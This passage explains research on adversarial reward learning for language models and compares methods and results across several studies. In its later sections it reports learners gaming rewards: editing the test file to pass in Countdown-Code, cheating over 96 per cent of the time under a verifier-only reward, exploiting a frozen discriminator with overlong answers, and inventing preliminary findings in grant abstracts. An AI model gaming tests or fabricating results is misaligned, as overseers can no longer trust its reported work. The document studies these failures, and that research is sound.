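In the two-state world, someone who knew that half the moves were slips could calculate (0.606 − 0.25)/0.5 ≈ 0.711 and recover the true gap of 1. The habit is harder to correct. Assuming that the expert is close to optimal makes it harder still, because that favours the explanation that the expert wants state 1. Watching the expert in a task whose goal is already known would reveal the habit, but only if the expert has the same habit in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may well have different biases in different tasks.

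## Adversarial reward learning in language models

A written answer can also serve as a demonstration. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt and the text so far are the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for that token are the policy. Reference answers from people or a stronger model replace the expert's recordings, and a second language model usually acts as the discriminator. Researchers call behaviour cloning on reference answers *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT).

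The main alternative is reinforcement learning with an exact check, such as running a program's tests. This works well for mathematics and code, but no such check exists for an essay or a research plan. Adversarial methods try to learn a reward for tasks without an exact check from good examples. Most of them update the policy with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

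### What known dynamics settle

Choosing a token simply adds it to the text, so the dynamics are deterministic and known unless the model also uses tools or talks to someone whose replies it cannot predict. With deterministic dynamics, the maximum entropy formula for whole trajectories holds exactly. The dynamics also stay the same for a new learner, so a shaped reward cannot mislead it as it did in the example of the car with swapped controls.

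Known dynamics also make part of the reward identifiable. Without discounting, and with a potential of zero for finished text, the shaping terms along an answer add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt. If the writer fits the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrations determine how much better one complete answer is than another to the same prompt. This is enough for GRPO, which only makes such comparisons.

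The demonstrations do not determine which tokens deserve the credit. Suppose a wrong first step makes a solution worth 1 less. A reward that subtracts 1 at that step predicts the same writing as one that subtracts 1 at the last token. Restricting the reward to states doesn't help, because each state is a text containing every token that led to it, so a reward for states can still express any preference among actions. The condition of linked states is also far from met, since two texts are linked only if they are identical except for their last token.

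Knowing the dynamics also does not make it possible to separate the writer's preferences from their habits. The score of a complete answer is the log of the probability that the writer would produce it, plus a constant for each prompt. A favourite phrase therefore raises the score just as a correct result does.

### Keeping style out of the reward

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn a reward for the reasoning in worked solutions. They call their method R-AIRL. A discriminator that simply separates the expert's solutions from the learner's can succeed by recognising style, so they changed the labels:

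- Positive examples are the expert's solutions, plus any of the learner's that reach the same final answer.
- Negative examples are the learner's solutions that reach a different answer, plus copies of the expert's solutions with errors added.

Each side now contains both styles. For school arithmetic, the added errors were flipped signs, altered numbers and swapped answers. For science and medical questions, ChatGPT-5.2 wrote plausible reasoning that led to a wrong option.

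The discriminator, which they call a critic, estimates the probability D(yₜ) that token yₜ belongs to a positive solution, given the text before it. The token's reward is

v(yₜ) = log D(yₜ) − log(1 − D(yₜ)).

This is AIRL's reward formula, but D is now an ordinary classifier that does not contain the policy's probabilities. With the new labels, the reward roughly predicts whether the final answer will match the expert's.

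Fanconi and colleagues trained the critic on the last token only ("sparse"), on every fifteenth token ("interval") or on every token ("dense"). Tokens without their own score take the next available score. The policy's reward is the average score over the solution, so padding a solution with tokens of average score doesn't increase the reward. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly, with an exact check on the final answer for comparison.

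| Task | Model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
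| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| Medicine (MedReason) | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Medicine (MedReason) | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| Medicine (MedReason) | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The best version of R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine settings, and so did the sparse version alone. The gains were large only in arithmetic; in the other four wins they were at most 2.5 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty. The exact check did better than R-AIRL in all nine settings.

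On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4 with dense rewards and 85.8 with sparse ones. A dense critic has to label every token of a failed solution as negative, including the correct early steps. Fanconi and colleagues think token-level training amplifies the critic's mistakes and makes the policy's reward noisier. In unstable runs, the learned reward can rise while accuracy does not. However, Qwen3-4B scored 89.6 with dense rewards on the same task.

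Most of the improvement came from the new labels. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy on arithmetic was 31 per cent without the answer-matching rule and 56 per cent with it. The rule raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and the added errors raised it further to 0.54. The added errors also cut the correlation between reward and formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

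This result weakens the claim that R-AIRL needs no verifier. When a question has one short answer, comparing the learner's answer with the expert's is an exact check. The rule would be much harder to apply to essays, because two good essays rarely match.

### Reusing the critic

The trained critic can rank answers. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per question and kept the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the failed dense run, where accuracy rose from 38.4 to 55.7. That is still 30 points below the sparse policy's accuracy without reranking.

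They also used the critic to locate errors. They took correct arithmetic solutions, changed one operator or number, and checked whether the sharpest fall in reward came within seven tokens of the change. The best critic succeeded 86.1 per cent of the time, but chance would have given 56 per cent. Dense critics passed a stricter test, which required the fall to come within one token of the change. The best one succeeded 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance.

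The critic's ability to locate errors probably comes from the errors added to the training data, because demonstrations alone do not show which step is to blame. A corrupted solution matches a positive one up to the error and differs from it afterwards, which teaches the critic to lower its score at that point. The test used the same kinds of error as the training data. For natural mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues give examples but no success rate.

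To test reuse across tasks and models, they trained interval critics based on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, each on one of the three datasets. The critics then ranked solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. All 18 combinations beat random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 points, which is good evidence that the critics learned something general. But picking the best of 16 answers is an easier test than training a new policy, because training can find answers that the critic wrongly scores highly.

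### A judge that receives only answers

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) removed the answer-matching rule and the worked solutions. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), a separate language model acts as judge. It receives the prompt and one final answer, but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability D that the answer is a reference. The learner's reward is D, or zero if the answer is badly formatted.

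When each question has one right answer and every reference is correct, imitating the references means answering correctly. If the learner is right half the time, the best possible judge gives a correct answer a score of D = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 and a wrong one 0. If the learner is right 90 per cent of the time, a correct answer still scores 0.53 and a wrong one 0. The training signal therefore lasts as long as the learner makes mistakes that the judge can recognise.

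Larger judges recognised them better. Bou and colleagues kept the learner fixed and varied the size of the judge on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, writing a small program that combines given numbers to reach a target (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

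| Task | Learner | SFT | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.5 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) | 93.8 |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 44.9 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 |
| Molecular formula | 8B | 94.5 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) | 67.9 |

Training with the larger judges matched training with the exact reward on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. One likely reason is that when all the sampled answers are wrong, the exact reward scores them equally and GRPO learns nothing from them, whereas a judge can still score a near miss above a wilder guess. Larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the learner's errors more closely.

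The comparison has some limits. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the exact-reward versions because it also has to learn its reward. They also tested the SFT models with reasoning switched off, so the 0.5 per cent in multiplication largely reflects how hard it is to write the product without any working. On molecular formulas, where working mattered less, SFT beat every other method.

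Countdown-Code also lets the learner cheat: it returns both its solution and the test file that checks it, so it could edit the test to accept anything. Bou and colleagues saw little of this under RAL, but their set-up gave the learner little reason to cheat. RAL's reward does not come from running the test, so editing the file gains nothing directly. The judge's input also stated whether the learner had modified the file, and every reference had left it unchanged, so a judge would easily learn to treat any edit as a sign that the output came from the learner. The result is therefore weak evidence that RAL prevents cheating when the judge's input does not flag edits.

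### Grant abstracts and invented findings

RAL's most ambitious test was a task whose output couldn't be checked exactly. A 32-billion-parameter learner, with a 235-billion-parameter judge, had to write the abstract of a real grant from the US National Institutes of Health given only its title. Evaluators then saw the title with the real abstract and a generated one, and tried to identify which was generated. The human evaluators had, or were working towards, a PhD in a biomedical field.

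| Writer | Scientists fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same model before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The scientists did no better than guessing against RAL. But their judgements alone don't clearly show that the training helped, because the untrained model had already fooled them 44 per cent of the time and the 95 per cent confidence interval for RAL is plus or minus 9 points. The five language models used as evaluators give stronger evidence of improvement.

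An abstract that looks real may not be sound. The learner was given only a title, yet one of its abstracts reports preliminary studies in which a new treatment for kidney injury outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice. Real applicants describe preliminary results, so the judge rewards abstracts that contain them, and the learner makes them up. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both models the real results in future work.

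### Teachers, pairs and verifiers

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the answers of a stronger teacher model, GPT-5-Chat. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), needs only the teacher's text. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student is rewarded with the score its own answer receives. When GPT-4o graded answers to chat prompts, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 for plain fine-tuning and 51.7 for the teacher.

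Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, also used only questions and reference answers. In their method, RARO, one model both writes answers and acts as the critic. The critic reasons about a pair of answers, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. Without ties, the critic has to guess between two equally good answers, which makes the reward noisy. On general mathematics problems, removing the tie option lowered a small model's accuracy from 41.3 to 38.6 per cent, and having the critic judge one answer at a time lowered it to 36.9. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RARO reached 57.5 per cent, compared with 49.3 for the best other method without a verifier and 66.2 for an exact reward. RARO's critic is always the same size as its learner, so the gap between RARO and the exact reward is consistent with Bou and colleagues' finding about judge size,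 although the tasks differ.

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original AIRL discriminator but treats a whole reasoning step as the action. The reference solutions are mostly the model's own, filtered to keep the correct ones, and the policy also receives an exact reward for its final answer. The method therefore requires tasks whose answers can be checked exactly. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 57.5 per cent.

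The filter determines what the discriminator learns. Suppose that the references are exactly the current model's correct solutions to a question. Compared with the model's solutions in general, a partial solution is then more common among the references by the factor P(correct | text so far)/P(correct). The best discriminator's log-odds are therefore

log P(correct | text so far) − log P(correct).

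If the model solves a question 25 per cent of the time and a good first step raises its chances to 50 per cent, the reward for that step is log(0.50/0.25) = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The reward predicts correctness because the filter selected for correct answers.

VARL uses both a verifier and demonstrations. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied the verifier's result, 0 or 1, by the discriminator's output D, so an answer must pass the check and resemble the demonstrations to score well. When fixing faulty programs, a model trained on the verifier alone tended to rewrite the whole program, while VARL matched its accuracy with small edits like those people make. The designer can also choose which features the discriminator receives, and therefore what the model imitates, as with Abbeel and Ng's driving features. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator complete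 short stories, it relied heavily on length and training became unstable. Summaries of plot, style and tone worked better.

### Which rewards outlast training

The strongest evidence for training the discriminator continuously comes from GAD. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student, trained a discriminator on its answers, then froze the discriminator and used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student had begun to exploit the reward by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. However, the frozen discriminator was trained on only one version of the student, so one saved at the end of adversarial training might do better.

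RAL gave a similar result in a test of writing biomedical abstracts. With a frozen general-purpose judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, the abstracts were varied and in the right field. The comparison does not isolate the effect of continued learning, because Haiku had also never trained on the references.

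*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a follow-up to GAD, shows that the discriminator's reward depends explicitly on which student answers the discriminator is trained against. The reward measures the current difference between student and teacher, so it may not remain useful when the student changes.

| System | Demonstrations | Check on correctness | Tested use of the finished reward |
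|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | Teacher's answers | None | None |
| RAL | Reference answers | None | None |
| VARL | Reference outputs | Verifier | None |
| RARO | Reference answers | None | Choosing among its own answers |
| R-AIRL | Worked solutions | Match with the reference answer | Ranking, including other tasks and models |
| AIRL-S | Mostly its own correct solutions | Exact | Search, including with other models |

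R-AIRL and AIRL-S offer the strongest evidence of a learned reward that stays useful after training. Jin and colleagues used the AIRL-S reward to choose among 64 solutions from each of four models, and it beat two existing reward models by 2.4 and 1.4 points on average. They define this reward as AIRL's f − log π rather than f, so it still contains the probabilities of the policy being trained. It nevertheless worked with other models, which suggests that steps that help one model reach a correct answer often help another. In both systems, though, the learned reward mainly predicts whether an answer will be correct, and much of that information came from checks on final answers.

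RARO is more interesting because it had no such check. After training, using its critic to judge a knockout tournament among 16 of the model's own answers raised the small model's accuracy on mathematics from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent. The critic therefore kept some ability to recognise good answers without seeing a reference answer. A model trained with an exact reward improved at a similar rate under the same procedure, so some of this ability may come from general skill at comparing solutions.

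For GAD, RAL and VARL, the evidence shows only that the learned reward works as a training signal that changes during training. Parts of RAL's judge may still be reusable, since its scores tracked errors in multiplication even as its accuracy at identifying the learner's outputs approached chance. Bou and colleagues treat the judge as something a user can discard. None of the tests trains a new policy from scratch on the finished reward, as Fu and colleagues did for robots.

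### Flawed reference answers

A judge trained on flawed references rewards a mistake whenever it is less common in the learner's outputs than in the references, just as GAIL's discriminator rewarded rolling through stop signs. In theory, the learner ends up making each mistake as often as it appears in the references.

Wrong reference answers would harm R-AIRL more directly, because the learner's correct solutions would go into the negative set and solutions that repeat the error would go into the positive set. Fanconi and colleagues did not test this, and Bou and colleagues kept only Countdown-Code references that passed an exact check.

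The closest test is Damani and colleagues' version of Countdown-Code, in which 10 per cent of the demonstrations cheat by editing the test file. The verifier runs the edited test, so it also rewards cheating. A model fine-tuned on these demonstrations and then trained on the verifier's reward alone cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. A model trained with VARL cheated 1 per cent of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Training on the discriminator alone also produced little cheating but barely improved accuracy.

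The 1 per cent is lower than the theory predicts. A perfect discriminator comparing these demonstrations with the current policy would score cheating above honest answers until cheating's share reached 10 per cent. VARL's replay buffer may explain the gap. Half of the learner's outputs used to train the discriminator come from a sample of everything generated so far, which would still include outputs from around step 30, when cheating briefly rose. If 30 per cent of the older outputs and 1 per cent of the recent ones cheated, cheating would make up 15.5 per cent of the discriminator's negative examples. The discriminator would then score cheating at D = 0.39 and honest answers at 0.52, which would keep cheating down.

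This protection works only if cheating is rarer in the demonstrations than in the learner's record. If most demonstrations contained cheating, the discriminator would reward cheating and penalise honest solutions, and the verifier would not prevent this. None of these studies tested demonstrations that were mostly flawed, or demonstrations with a mistake that the learner did not already tend to make.
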